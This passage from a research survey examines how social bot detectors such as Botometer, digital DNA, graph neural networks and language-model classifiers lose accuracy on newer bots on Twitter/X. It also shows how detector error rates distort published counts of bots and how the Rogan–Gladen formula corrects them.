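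The version released to the public was also different from the one these figures describe. Before the release, the developers added accounts from all of the held-out datasets to the training data. Training on more kinds of bot should improve a detector, but it left them with no outside test of the released version. The only figure they give for that version is a cross-validated AUC of 0.99. In the same year, Cresci recommended that researchers test every detector on other types of bot and on later accounts, which requires data that developers keep out of training.

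### How many new labels does it take?

Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues also measured how fast each design learned from new accounts. They held out Varol and colleagues' accounts, then added up to 800 of them to the training data, 50 at a time. Version 3 learned slowly because its forest already had over 67,000 accounts. Each tree is built from the questions that best separate all its training accounts, so adding 50 hardly changes them. The new design leaves the old forests unchanged and trains an extra one on the new accounts, and its F1 rose faster.

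The small size of the old training set probably also explains why the LOBO classifier could learn some botnets from a handful of examples. The set had at most 500 bots of each class, so adding 32 new ones could affect what the classifier learned.

At the 35 seconds that Varol's volunteers spent on each account, one person can label 800 accounts in about eight hours. Finding the right accounts to label takes much longer. If a new botnet makes up one account in a thousand, somebody who labels random accounts has to go through about 32,000 to find 32 of its bots, which takes over 300 hours. This assumes that the person recognises the bots, but crowd workers missed three quarters of the social spambots.

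In practice, Botometer's developers waited for someone to stumble on a botnet, study it and publish the accounts.

| Bots | Active or collected | In Botometer's training data from |
|---|---|---|
| Fake followers bought by Cresci and colleagues | 2013 | 2018 |
| Politician's bots | 2014 | 2018 |
| Varol and colleagues' hand-labelled bots | 2015–2016 | 2016 |
| Gilani and colleagues' hand-labelled bots | 2016 | 2020 |
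| Bots that tweet about stocks | 2017 | 2020 |
| Italian retweeting bots | 2018 | 2020 |

The only short delay was for accounts the developers had collected and labelled themselves. The other delays were two to five years, long enough for an operator to finish a campaign and abandon the accounts. The Bursty bots, described in a 2017 paper, were still missing from the training data listed in *Botometer 101* five years later.

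A detector gives no warning when it misses a type of bot that nobody has labelled. It gives these accounts low scores, as it does for people, and its measured accuracy stays high because the test data doesn't contain them. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues leave a way of noticing new types to future work. User complaints are of limited help, because 73% of the 529 accounts in the dataset built from them turned out to be people. This suggests that users mostly noticed when Botometer flagged someone who wasn't a bot.

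Labels can also become outdated. When the specialist classifiers and version 3 gave different results for 332 accounts labelled human, mostly from the 2011 honeypot study, the researchers inspected 50 of them. Most had been inactive for years, had turned to spam, or were controlled by other companies' apps, though they had probably belonged to people in 2011. Version 4 therefore dropped the honeypot dataset, which had been used to build the first BotOrNot? system.

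Twitter's suspensions further reduce the supply of training data. Botometer calculates its features from an account's recent tweets, which outsiders can't download once Twitter has suspended the account. When the developers collected cresci-2017 again, 7,049 of its 10,894 bots were left. The midterm-2018 set lost all of its 42,446 bots between the data-selection study and Botometer version 4, presumably for the same reason. A developer who adds a feature therefore has to retrain on the bots that Twitter failed to catch or chose to leave up.

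### After Twitter closed its data

All this work relied on free data. Michigan Public's *Twitter's new data access rules will make social media research harder* (2023) credits Twitter's long-standing free access for much of what researchers know about discussion on social media. In February 2023 Twitter announced that free access would end on the 9th of that month, according to Popular Science's *Twitter’s latest bad idea will kill vital research and fun bot accounts*. An opinion article in The Hill put the new price at up to $42,000 a month for the same data or less, and predicted that nonprofit groups would have to give up, naming the Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe), the Indiana University centre that runs Botometer.

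Botometer had to download up to 200 tweets for each account it scored, so it couldn't keep working as it had. According to OSoMe's *botometer*, the documentation for its official software package, the replacement, Botometer X, has since June 2024 looked up archived scores calculated from data collected before June 2023. Users don't need an X developer account, but accounts opened after June 2023 have no score, and accounts that have changed hands since then keep their old scores.

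According to Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*, users can also supply an account's data and get a new score. They still have to obtain the data from X, and getting a new score doesn't retrain the model. The archived scores come from BotometerLite, whose training accounts had all been labelled by 2019. One of its 20 features is the verified badge, which X now sells. Qiao and colleagues trained a similar model, a random forest, on profile data, and it did badly on bots that run on language models.

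No public general-purpose detector for X seems to be retrained regularly in 2026. Researchers still publish new classifiers, such as Katyal's, but publishing a classifier doesn't mean that anyone will maintain it as a service. OSoMe (2026) released updates to several of its public tools on 28 October. The announcement's main picture is a screenshot with "BotometerBlue" in its file name, so there may be a new Botometer, perhaps for Bluesky, a rival of X. A detector for another platform would need labelled accounts from that platform, so it would face the same delay.

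Hutchinson (2026), in *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, reports that X has introduced a test of whether a human runs a suspect profile. Unlike retraining, this test doesn't need examples of similar bots, so in principle it could catch a type that nobody has labelled. But X must first decide which profiles are suspect. The tool also belongs to X, so it doesn't replace what researchers lost in 2023.

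## Do detectors based on groups, networks or language models last longer?

Retraining keeps a detector accurate only if someone finds and labels each new kind of bot, which has usually taken years. Some researchers have instead looked for signs of automation that might outlast any one kind of bot. They compare accounts, use the links between them, or use language models to analyze profiles and posts. These approaches have scored well on benchmarks, but so did older detectors that later lost accuracy. Few researchers have tested whether the newer approaches still work on later bots or unfamiliar kinds of bot.

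### Why a botnet might be harder to disguise than a bot

An operator can make a bot look like a person by giving it a stolen photo, an invented biography and a daily quotation. Hiding a thousand such bots is harder because they all serve the same goal. The politician's bots in Rome could tweet any quotations, but they all had to retweet the candidate. Cresci and colleagues argued in 2017 that a large enough group of bots will leave traces of automation, however sophisticated each bot is.

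Under Yang and colleagues' comparison of cost and profit, a behaviour that the goal requires is a robust feature, because an operator who drops it has nothing left to sell. The politician needed retweets, but they didn't all have to arrive within minutes or come from accounts with similar histories. Bots share such traits because it is convenient to run them all with one program, and an operator could vary them at some cost. How long a group-based detector lasts therefore depends on which shared traits it uses.

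A method published by Viswanath and colleagues in 2015 compares the distribution of join dates or follower counts in a group of accounts with the distribution in a group known to be clean. When Cresci and colleagues applied both measures to their own data, the genuine accounts were spread almost evenly across the range, while the social spambots were not. The method can detect that somebody has added bots to a candidate's retweeters, but it can't identify which retweeters are bots.

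### Digital DNA

Cresci and colleagues' own method, digital DNA, does pick out individual bots. It turns an account's history into a string, with one letter for each action in chronological order. With T for a tweet, C for a reply and A for a retweet, an account that tweets twice, retweets, tweets, replies and tweets again becomes TTATCT. The method ignores the content of the tweets and looks for long sequences of letters that many accounts share.

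Suppose a group has five accounts, and these are their last ten actions.

| Account | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ana | TTCATCCTAT |
| Ben | CATTTACTCC |
| Bot 1 | TCTAATATAC |
| Bot 2 | CCTAATATAT |
| Bot 3 | ATAATATACT |

None of the strings looks odd by itself. The longest common substring of two strings is the longest unbroken run of letters that appears in both. For Bot 1 and Bot 2, it is the eight-letter run CTAATATA. The method finds the longest run that at least two accounts share, then the longest that at least three share, and so on up to the whole group.

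| Accounts that must share the run | A longest shared run | Length |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | CTAATATA | 8 |
| At least 3 | TAATATA | 7 |
| At least 4 | TAT | 3 |
| All 5 | AT | 2 |

The shared run shrinks from seven letters to three once the group has to include a person, so the three accounts that share the seven-letter run are the suspects. This method needs no labeled accounts and doesn't depend on the bots resembling earlier ones.

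Cresci and colleagues tested digital DNA and two other unsupervised detectors on the politician's bots and the Amazon bots, each mixed with an equal number of genuine accounts.

| Detector | Bots | F1 | Bots caught | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital DNA | Politician's | 0.977 | 97% | 2% |
| Digital DNA | Amazon | 0.923 | 86% | 0% |
| Graph clustering (modified) | Politician's | 0.944 | 94% | 6% |
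| Graph clustering (modified) | Amazon | 0.923 | 94% | 9% |
| Clustering mostly by text | Politician's | 0.435 | 36% | 30% |
| Clustering mostly by text | Amazon | 0.370 | 31% | 35% |

Digital DNA and graph clustering did far better on the politician's bots than the supervised detectors, which caught about a fifth of them. On the Amazon bots, the two methods did no better than BotOrNot? once its published figures are corrected.

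The lack of labels can't explain the good results, because the text-based method also used no labels and failed. It sorts accounts by 126 features, 95 of which come from the text of tweets, and the bots' quotations and retweets resembled what people post. A detector that compares accounts works only if it uses a trait that the bots share and people don't.

Graph clustering connects accounts in a network, weighted by how similarly they use links, hashtags, mentions and retweets, and looks for clusters. The original version put every account into a single cluster. Changing the settings didn't help, so Cresci and colleagues replaced the clustering algorithm. They could tell without labels that a single cluster was useless, but they needed the labels to know that the new clusters separated bots from people. The scores of 0.944 and 0.923 therefore come from a version that the researchers had adjusted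 on the test accounts.

Cresci and colleagues had also found the bots by comparing accounts with one another, which favours group-based methods. A bot that didn't behave like the others would have been hard to find this way, so the test sets probably contain few such bots. Hays and colleagues made the same criticism of the detector that uses retweet timing.

These tests also didn't involve later bots. The team had already reported results on the same test sets in 2016, when it introduced digital DNA.

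### Small botnets and organised people

The argument for judging groups applies only to a "large enough" group, and the 2017 tests used sets of 991 and 464 bots, each from a single operation. Some people do little but tweet for weeks at a time, so any two of them share a long run of Ts. A botnet of five accounts with an equally long shared run would be hard to distinguish from a few such people. A loosely coordinated botnet is also hard to find, because bots that each run on their own schedule share only short runs.

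Researchers also have to choose which accounts to compare. Cresci and colleagues found the politician's bots by looking at everyone who retweeted him. Someone who doesn't know which candidate, hashtag or product a botnet is promoting has no obvious group to start from.

Real people also coordinate, as when fans retweet a singer within minutes of a new post or activists join follow trains. By Cresci and colleagues' count, about half of the candidate's retweeters in Rome were genuine. But the genuine accounts in the digital DNA tests belonged to people who had answered a stranger's question, rather than to these supporters, and most of them had no reason to act together. The low false positive rates are therefore a poor guide to how often the method would flag an enthusiastic but genuine campaign. A test on the candidate's real supporters would have been much more informative.

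### Simulating the next generation of bots

Researchers usually study a new kind of bot after it has appeared. Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, tried to anticipate one by simulating how bots might evolve to escape detection by digital DNA.

They used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with groups of invented action strings, changes and recombines them at random, and keeps the groups that score best. A group scored well if its members resembled one another about as much as real people do. Similarity was judged by how quickly the longest run of actions shared by a set of accounts shrinks as the set grows. After thousands of rounds, the total similarity within the simulated groups was only 3% above that of 3,474 genuine accounts.

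The researchers tested digital DNA on a mix of genuine accounts and some of these simulated bots. The method's F1 was 0.298, compared with 0.923 on the Amazon bots. It caught 21% of the simulated bots and flagged 20% of the genuine accounts, so it did about as well as picking accounts at random.

They also tried the two other unsupervised detectors. Graph clustering had an accuracy of 0.495, about the same as guessing. The text-based method scored 0.480, slightly better than its 0.435 on the politician's bots, so the simulated evolution didn't lower its accuracy. But both methods use the content of posts, and the simulated bots are only strings of actions. The paper doesn't explain what posts the bots were supposed to have written, so these two results are hard to interpret.

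Cresci and colleagues then looked for a weakness in the simulated bots and found one in their entropy, a measure of how evenly an account divides its activity among tweets, replies and retweets. It is 0 for an account that only tweets and 1 for an account that does all three equally often. An account whose actions are 60% tweets, 30% retweets and 10% replies has an entropy of 0.82. The genuine accounts averaged 0.8 and the simulated bots about 1.

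The researchers propose adding entropy to existing detectors, but they didn't build or test a detector that uses it. The weakness may also be a by-product of the simulation. The algorithm rewarded groups of accounts for resembling groups of people, whether or not each account had human habits. An operator, or a second run of the algorithm, could also aim for an entropy of 0.8. This would start a cycle like the one Dalvi and colleagues saw between their spam filter and its simulated spammer.

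The simulation also leaves out the main reason to expect group-based detection to last, which is that a botnet's task leaves traces in whom it retweets and when. The simulated bots only had to resemble people, whereas the politician's bots had to retweet the candidate. A string of Ts, Cs and As doesn't record whom an account retweets or when. The experiment is good evidence that operators could defeat this version of digital DNA, but it doesn't test whether they could also hide the traces of a real campaign.

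### Using the links between accounts

A graph neural network is a supervised classifier that describes each account partly by its neighbours, such as the accounts it follows. Each account starts with a list of numbers computed from its own profile and posts. At each step, the network combines an account's list with a summary of its neighbours' lists, using weights learned from labelled accounts. After two steps, an account's list also reflects the neighbours of its neighbours.

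Suppose the list has one number, a suspicion score. A well-disguised bot scores 0.2, but its three neighbours score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, an average of 0.8. If the network gives equal weight to the account's own score and this average, the bot's score rises to 0.5. A person who scores 0.2 and whose neighbours average 0.2 stays at 0.2.

Averaging over linked accounts helps if bots are linked mainly to other bots. Most followers of the politician's bots were genuine, so averaging over followers would have made those bots look more human and some of the genuine followers look more like bots.

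The most extensive comparison of published detectors is in the 2022 TwiBot-22 paper, which rebuilt 35 of them and tested them on nine datasets. Detectors that used links between accounts generally did better than those that used only features or only text. Seven earlier feature-based classifiers had helped to label TwiBot-22, which if anything gave feature-based detectors an advantage on that dataset. But these tests trained and evaluated each detector on the same dataset. When the paper tested detectors on unfamiliar communities of users, the feature-based LOBO classifier beat the graph network GAT on average.

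Qiao and colleagues ran a harder test in 2026. They trained five graph networks on cresci-2015, whose bots are all fake followers bought in 2013, and tested them on TwiBot-20. Macro-F1 ranged from 44% to 67%. Results also varied with the random seed used in training, and the weakest network's score had a standard deviation of 19 points. AdaBoost, an older algorithm that combines many simple classifiers, scored 68% using only profile data, but it had the advantage of training on 13 datasets instead of one.

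Qiao and colleagues then gave the same five networks better descriptions of each account, from a language model trained on the 13 datasets. All five improved, to between 76.3% and 76.7%. The language model scored 76.7% on the same accounts without links. The links therefore seem to have added nothing, and the improvement came from the descriptions.

Graph networks also need data such as follower lists, which X no longer supplies on its Basic and Pro access tiers.

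### Bots that write with language models

A bot that writes with a language model doesn't need to repeat itself or copy quotations. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, two of Botometer's developers, described fox8, a botnet of 1,140 Twitter accounts that used a language model. They found it by searching for tweets in which bots had accidentally posted generated text that identified its writer as an AI. This kind of search misses botnets whose operators filter out such text, so fox8 is probably one of the more carelessly run botnets that use language models.

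Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, built a detector for such bots. It combines three sources of information:

- Profile data, including the account's creation date and counts of followers and posts. A small language model, GPT-2, reads the text of the profile.
- The sequence of posts, replies and retweets, which the detector compresses like a computer file. A repetitive sequence compresses to a smaller size.
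- Scores from two programs that estimate how likely it is that a language model wrote a given tweet.

Wang and colleagues tested the detector on fox8, paired with 1,140 human accounts, and on BotSim-24, a dataset of bots from a simulated social network. They randomly split each dataset into training, validation and test accounts. The table gives the accuracy of the full detector and of versions that use only one source.

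| Information used | fox8 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three sources | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile data only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Sequence of actions only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Scores for machine-written text only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

Profile information alone did as well as the full detector on fox8 and better on BotSim-24, so the features designed for language-model bots added nothing. Detectors have used this kind of information since 2010, and it was almost sufficient by itself. One account that Wang and colleagues examine in detail, "BTC Hope", had a biography full of cryptocurrency hashtags and followed far more accounts than followed it back. A language model can improve a bot's writing without changing these traits.

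Yet the random forest that Qiao and colleagues trained on older profiles had a macro-F1 of only 23% on fox8. This looks like model decay, since a model trained on some of these bots could still use profile data to tell them from people. But that model may have relied on creation dates. The human accounts paired with fox8 come from four older datasets, the latest from 2019, so all these people had joined Twitter by then. If many of the bots joined later, a classifier could do well using creation date alone, as the decision tree did on the 2011 honeypot accounts.

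The random split also makes the test easy, because all the fox8 bots belong to one botnet and the test bots therefore have the same operator as the training bots. Echeverría and colleagues showed that a high score of this kind is a poor guide to how well a detector will do on a new botnet. Wang and colleagues tested TRACE-Bot with less training data and with different proportions of bots, but not on an unseen botnet. They acknowledge that its performance on traditional bots is still largely unknown.

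They also ran 11 published detectors on the same data. A compression-based version of digital DNA was 82% accurate on fox8 and 53% accurate on BotSim-24. UnDBot, an unsupervised detector that looks for communities of accounts, caught nearly every fox8 bot, but its precision of 51% implies that it also flagged about 96% of the people. A graph network called CACL did nearly as well as TRACE-Bot on both datasets. Group-based and network methods were among both the best and the worst, so the results don't favour any one family of detectors.

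### A detector trained to ignore where accounts came from

Qiao and colleagues tested their own detector, MGDIL, on later datasets. Hays and colleagues found that a simple classifier can often identify which dataset an account comes from, and MGDIL addresses this problem.

1. Turn the profile into sentences, and mark any missing item as unavailable, so that accounts from different datasets have the same format.
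2. Have a language model summarise the account's posts under five headings: theme, sentiment, emotional tone, style and purpose.
3. Train a smaller language model to tell bots from people using the profile and the summary.
4. At the same time, train a second classifier to guess which dataset each account came from, and adjust the language model so that this guess becomes harder.
5. Push the model to describe bots from different datasets in similar ways, and do the same for people.

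The researchers trained MGDIL on 13 datasets published up to 2019 and tested it on TwiBot-20 and fox8. The table gives macro-F1.

| Detector | TwiBot-20 | fox8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest on profiles | 60% | 23% |
| AdaBoost on profiles | 68% | 27% |
| Small neural network on profiles | 70% | 52% |
| RoBERTa, an older language model, trained on posts | 49% | 80% |
| Three language models, prompted without training | 39–53% | 39–57% |
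| MGDIL | 77% | 94% |

This is the best result on later bots among the detectors discussed here. The small neural network, which used profiles, did better on TwiBot-20, while RoBERTa, which used posts, did better on fox8. MGDIL depended less on whether it used profiles or posts, since a version that used only profiles still scored 77% on TwiBot-20 and 87% on fox8.

The fourth and fifth steps helped the profile-only version most, which scored just 35% on fox8 without them. Their effect on the full detector is less clear. Without them, it scored 74% on TwiBot-20 and 89% on fox8 in one comparison, but 73% and 70% in another that seems to use the same model. In both comparisons, the steps added only two to four points on TwiBot-20. This may be partly because several of the 13 datasets contain only bots or only people, such as the porn bots and the celebrities. For these accounts, the dataset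 determines the label, so removing information about which dataset an account came from also removes some of what separates bots from people.

The fox8 score could be too high. Three of the four datasets that supplied fox8's human accounts are also among the 13 that MGDIL trained on, so the detector may have trained on some of the same accounts. Qiao and colleagues may have removed the repeated accounts, since they didn't test on the original balanced set. One of the prompted language models had an accuracy of 80% and a macro-F1 of 57%, which is impossible with equal numbers of bots and people. On TwiBot-20, where this problem doesn't arise, MGDIL's accuracy was about 80%.

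Asking a language model whether an account is a bot has worked poorly so far. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* reports accuracies of 81% on cresci-2017, 67% on TwiBot-20 and 69% on the 2011 honeypot accounts for a language model given only a few examples. The decision trees of Hays and colleagues reached 98%, 82% and 91% on the same datasets with one or two questions. The comparison favors the trees, because they had learned the quirks of each dataset and the language model had not. The language models in the ensembles paper were also small or fairly old, but when Qiao and colleagues prompted a much larger and newer one, DeepSeek-V3.2, its macro-F1 was only 39% on TwiBot-20 and 57% on fox8.

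Detectors that read text with language models also lose accuracy when operators adapt their bots' writing to evade them.

### Testing on later accounts and other platforms

Many detectors are still tested mainly on familiar benchmarks. *CSC* (2026) describes a detector that looks for disagreement between different kinds of data about the same account. Its developers tested it on artificially disguised text, which they call a controlled proxy rather than a full simulation of bots that use language models. They also found that its results on TwiBot-22 depend on the choice of cut-off, as Botometer's developers had found with new accounts.

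In August 2026, Xiong, Jiang and colleagues called for stricter tests in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*. They want researchers to train detectors on data from past elections and test them on current discussion, and to train on X and test on another platform, such as Mastodon. They also want the human accounts in the data to include harmless users who post as often as bots do. They warn that scores above 98% may reflect overlap between training and test data, for example when accounts from one retweet network end up in both.

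Training a detector on older accounts and testing it on newer ones isolates the effect of age only if researchers collected both sets in the same way. The datasets that Qiao and colleagues used don't meet this condition. Testing a detector on a different platform is even harder, because some features have no equivalent there.

Xiong and colleagues also recommend measuring the entropy of an account's actions, on the assumption that people's behaviour is varied and bots' behaviour is repetitive. TRACE-Bot's compression step relies on the same assumption. Cresci and colleagues' simulated bots were more varied than people, so a detector that treated low entropy as the sign of a bot would have classified them as human. A detector could flag accounts at both extremes, but a bot with average entropy would still evade it.

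Another proposal in the survey is to let detectors keep learning after release from the new accounts they classify. This would avoid waiting for human labels, but detectors would also train on their own mistakes. If a detector wrongly flagged members of a small community who post in an unusual way, it would treat them as examples of bots and flag more people like them. Xiong and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases to human reviewers, who would again have to recognise the new bots.

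## What happens when an ageing detector is used to count bots?

Many researchers ran Botometer to find out how many bots took part in an election campaign, a debate about vaccines or a discussion of a stock. In a typical study, they collected the accounts that had tweeted about the subject, scored them, counted every account above some cut-off as a bot, and drew conclusions about what the bots were doing.

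Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, found 918 results on Google Scholar for Botometer's two names in July 2020. Gallwitz and Kreil found 1,720 in May 2022. Not all of these works used the tool, but some prominent ones did. One estimated that bots posted 19% of tweets during the 2016 US presidential election. Keller and Klinger reported that bots made up 9.9% of the followers of German political parties during the 2017 campaign. Pew Research Center concluded in 2018 that automated accounts posted two thirds of tweeted links to popular websites. In health research, *Social Bots' Sentiment Engagement in Health Emergencies* (2020) counted every account that scored above 0.5 as a social bot. Economists have also used Botometer to study the stock market.

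### What the count measures

The accounts that a detector flags are a mixture of bots it caught and people it got wrong. If prevalence is the true share of bots among the accounts examined, then

share flagged = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

BotOrNot? had a recall of 0.208 and a specificity of 0.918 on the Roman politician's bots. On the Amazon bots, its recall was 0.950 and, with the typo corrected, its specificity was the same. The table shows what BotOrNot? would report in a discussion that contained one kind of bot or the other.

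| True share of bots | Flagged, if they are like the politician's | Flagged accounts that are bots | Flagged, if they are like the Amazon bots | Flagged accounts that are bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.2% | 0% | 8.2% | 0% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 22% | 16.9% | 56% |
| 20% | 10.7% | 39% | 25.6% | 74% |

With the politician's bots, the estimated share of bots rises by only 2.5 percentage points when the true share rises from zero to 20%, so most of the figure a researcher would report is the false positive rate.

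Comparisons between topics or years are no more reliable. Suppose bots like Amazon's make up 10% of a discussion one year, and a few years later bots like the politician's make up 20%. The share flagged falls from 16.9% to 10.7%, so a researcher would report that bots had become rarer when their share had doubled. The flagged share can also rise when there are no bots. The false positive rate of Yang and colleagues' detector was 0.4% in their own tests and 13.9% on the genuine accounts in the politician's test set. It could therefore flag 0.4% of one sample made up entirely of people and 13.9% of another.

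### Testing Botometer on politicians and declared bots

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested version 3 of Botometer on accounts that were easy to classify. The human accounts belonged to 516 members of the German parliament and 502 members of the US Congress. The bots were 928 accounts, mostly openly automated ones from the Botwiki archive, and 27 German-language bots. The researchers also included 2,161 of the accounts that Varol and colleagues had labelled by hand. They scored every account daily from 3 March to 2 June 2019, for a total of 374,724 scores.

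The AUC was 0.85 for all the accounts, 0.93 for separating the US politicians from the bots, and 0.77 for separating the German politicians from the same bots. The figure for US politicians may overstate the detector's accuracy. In May 2019 Botometer flagged only 0.4% of members of Congress, down from 47% a year earlier, and Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had added these accounts to the training data.

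Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, and looked at two cut-offs from published studies. Keller and Klinger had used a bot score of 0.76, and another team had used 0.25 on Botometer's "complete automation probability" (CAP), which adjusts the score on the assumption that 15% of accounts are bots. The last column, derived from the other two, shows what a study would have reported.

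| Accounts | Cut-off | Flagged accounts that are bots | Bots caught | Reported share of bots (true share 15%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Score 0.76 | 59% | 20% | 5.1% |
| German politicians and bots | Score 0.76 | 24% | 10% | 6.3% |
| All | CAP 0.25 | 55% | 29% | 7.9% |
| German politicians and bots | CAP 0.25 | 30% | 18% | 9.0% |

The second row implies a false positive rate of about 5.6%, so Botometer would have reported 5.6% bots in a German sample with none and 6.3% in one with 15%. Keller and Klinger found that the share of bots among party followers rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the campaign. If these error rates applied to their accounts, the true share would have had to rise by more than 60 points to produce that change. The rates probably didn't apply exactly, because party followers aren't politicians and Keller and Klinger probably used an earlier version of Botometer. But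 a small change in the kind of people who followed the parties would explain the rise much more easily than a large increase in bots.

Individual scores also changed. Over the three months, 27% of the Botwiki-type bots, 22% of the German bots, 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the US politicians scored both above and below the 0.76 cut-off. Botometer uses only recent tweets, so an active account's score changes as it posts. These changes needn't alter the bot count much, since some accounts cross in each direction, but a study that follows particular "bots" would get a different list depending on the day.

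In the paper that introduced version 4, Botometer's developers, Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues, object that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser assumed that no politician's account is automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser did check by hand all 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76. One had linked her Facebook account so that her posts also went out on Twitter, and most of the others had been inactive.

The second objection is that Rauchfleisch and Kaiser could not score suspended accounts. Because Twitter removes the more obvious bots, this may have made Botometer look worse than it was. The objection is reasonable in principle, but it has little support in the accounts that Varol and colleagues had labelled, where 15% of the bots and 16% of the people were missing from the analysis.

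The test has other limits. Openly declared bots are not social bots, and Rauchfleisch and Kaiser expected Botometer to find them more easily than bots in disguise. The 15% is itself a Botometer estimate, from Varol and colleagues. With Twitter's own figure of 5%, the error rates in the first row imply that 30% of flagged accounts are bots, instead of 59%.

### Are all the studies invalid?

Gallwitz and Kreil go much further than Rauchfleisch and Kaiser. They write that bot studies based on Botometer have "just investigated false positives and artifacts of this approach", and they recommend ignoring any claim about the number or influence of bots that doesn't include a list of accounts.

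Their theoretical argument is that choosing a cut-off amounts to assuming how common bots are, which is what the study was supposed to find out. Suppose a certain score is 20 times as common among bots as among people. If 15% of accounts are bots, an account with that score has a 78% chance of being one. If 2% are bots, the chance is 29%. Researchers who expect many bots will therefore choose a lower cut-off and count more accounts as bots.

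The 15% built into the CAP score has the same problem. It is the top of the 9% to 15% range that Varol and colleagues estimated for English-language accounts with more than 200 tweets in total and more than 90 in the previous three months. Varol (2022), in *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?*, points out that Twitter's 5% describes a different population, the users who could see its advertising on a given day, and uses Twitter's own idea of a fake account. The two figures therefore don't contradict each other, but neither can safely be applied to accounts that tweet about masks or follow a German party.

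Their other argument is that flagged accounts turn out to be people, as with the 109 party followers and 121 vaccine tweeters they inspected. The party followers came from their repeat of Keller and Klinger's study in May 2019. With the same cut-off, Botometer flagged 51.8% of the followers, compared with 9.9% in the original study. The developers had probably released a new version in between, and they warn in *Botometer 101* that results from different versions usually aren't comparable.

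At the more common cut-off of 0.5, Botometer flagged 67% of the party followers but only 3.8% of the accounts in the vaccine study. Gallwitz and Kreil attribute the difference to how the researchers found the accounts. Anyone can follow a party and then never tweet again, and Botometer gave high scores to inactive accounts. Any new account with a single tweet scored close to the maximum. The vaccine study collected accounts that had tweeted about vaccines, so it included few inactive ones. The difference is therefore probably very weak evidence about bots.

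Two other teams checked their own samples by hand, as Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had advised. One looked at 500 random accounts from a debate about masks and found no bots, while Botometer had flagged 29 (5.8%). The other checked 68 flagged accounts among 675 that had tweeted about vaccines, and found one automated account, which shared posts from a personal blog. If the first team could recognise bots, fewer than about 0.6% of the accounts in the mask debate were bots, and a study that trusted Botometer would have reported roughly ten times that share.

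These checks justify distrust of any uncorrected count, but they don't show that every study found only false positives. Gallwitz and Kreil inspected two sets of flagged accounts, both from subjects where bots may have been rare. They conclude that the best guess for the number of bots among the German followers is zero, because Botometer should do no worse than a random number generator. Detectors sometimes do worse, as when the LOBO classifier flagged unseen Talnts bots a third as often as it flagged people. The definition of a bot matters too. Pew was counting automated accounts of every kind, so a newspaper's automatic feed belongs in its count even though it is not a social bot.

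The bot count also depends on the detector. Martini and colleagues (2021) compared three ways of detecting bots in five political discussions, and Cresci and colleagues cite the study as a warning that different detectors classify accounts inconsistently.

### Accounts that platforms removed later

Cresci and colleagues reject the claim that all bot research is useless, arguing that platforms have removed accounts researchers identified as bots and, in other cases, have independently removed many of the same accounts.

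The best example involving Botometer comes from the 2018 US midterm elections. Bing (2018), in *Twitter deletes over 10,000 accounts seeking to discourage voting*, reported that Twitter had deleted more than 10,000 automated accounts after the Democratic Party flagged their tweets, which falsely appeared to come from Democrats. According to VOA, the party had built its system for finding such accounts partly from Botometer. The party also had the tweets as evidence, so the deletions don't show how well Botometer would have done alone.

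Pew found that Twitter later suspended a higher share of the accounts Pew had suspected of being bots than of those it had judged human, which is evidence that the scores help tell bots from humans. Pew also says it chose its cut-off to get the overall share of links posted by bots right, not to classify individual accounts. This is sensible, since misses and false alarms can cancel out in a total. But they cancel only in a sample with about the same proportion and kinds of bots as the one used to set the cut-off.

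*Cashtag piggybacking* (Cresci, Lillo and colleagues, 2018) examined 25,957 suspicious accounts that had tweeted about stocks. Twitter suspended 9,490 of them (37%) within months, and digital DNA had labelled 94% of the suspended accounts as bots. The 94% is strong evidence for the method only if it had labelled a much smaller share of the accounts that Twitter left alone. Unlike Botometer, digital DNA compares accounts with one another, so its success doesn't show that Botometer is accurate.

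Cresci and colleagues also cite *Charting the Landscape of Online Cryptocurrency Manipulation* (Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues, 2020), which found that more than 56% of the Twitter accounts sharing invitations to certain chat channels were bots or had been suspended. Because the figure already includes suspended accounts, the suspensions are not an independent check on it. Still, it suggests that bots are common in some parts of Twitter, where even a mediocre detector's flags will often be right.

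Twitter's removals can confirm that particular accounts were harmful, but a count also depends on the bots that the detector missed and the people it flagged. Twitter's decisions are a poor substitute for labels because it also suspends people who break its rules, and it left 95% of the Roman politician's bots active.

### Correcting the count

A researcher who knows the detector's recall and specificity can solve the formula for the prevalence:

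prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. It largely resolves the circularity objection, because it works for any cut-off and needs no assumption about how common bots are. In the example with the politician's bots, a flagged share of 9.46% gives 0.0126 / 0.126 = 10%, which is correct.

The small denominator magnifies any mistake in the error rates. The same count would mean 17% bots if the true specificity were 0.928 instead of 0.918, and 2% if it were 0.908. If the bots were like Amazon's, with a recall of 0.95, the count would mean 1.5% bots. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which applies the formula to language models that check the work of automated agents, gives a similar warning. With a recall of about 0.2, a reported rate of 10% implies a true rate between 29% and 56%, depending on the specificity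 assumed.

To estimate a specificity of about 0.92 to within one percentage point, a researcher has to label about 2,900 genuine accounts from the discussion being studied. If a tenth of the accounts are bots, that means labelling about 3,200 random accounts. Counting the bots in that sample would already give the prevalence to within about one percentage point, so a weak detector adds nothing. A detector with high recall and specificity is more useful, because a small labelled sample is enough to correct its count over millions of accounts. In both cases the labellers have to recognise the bots, and the 2017 crowd workers caught only 8% of the politician's bots.

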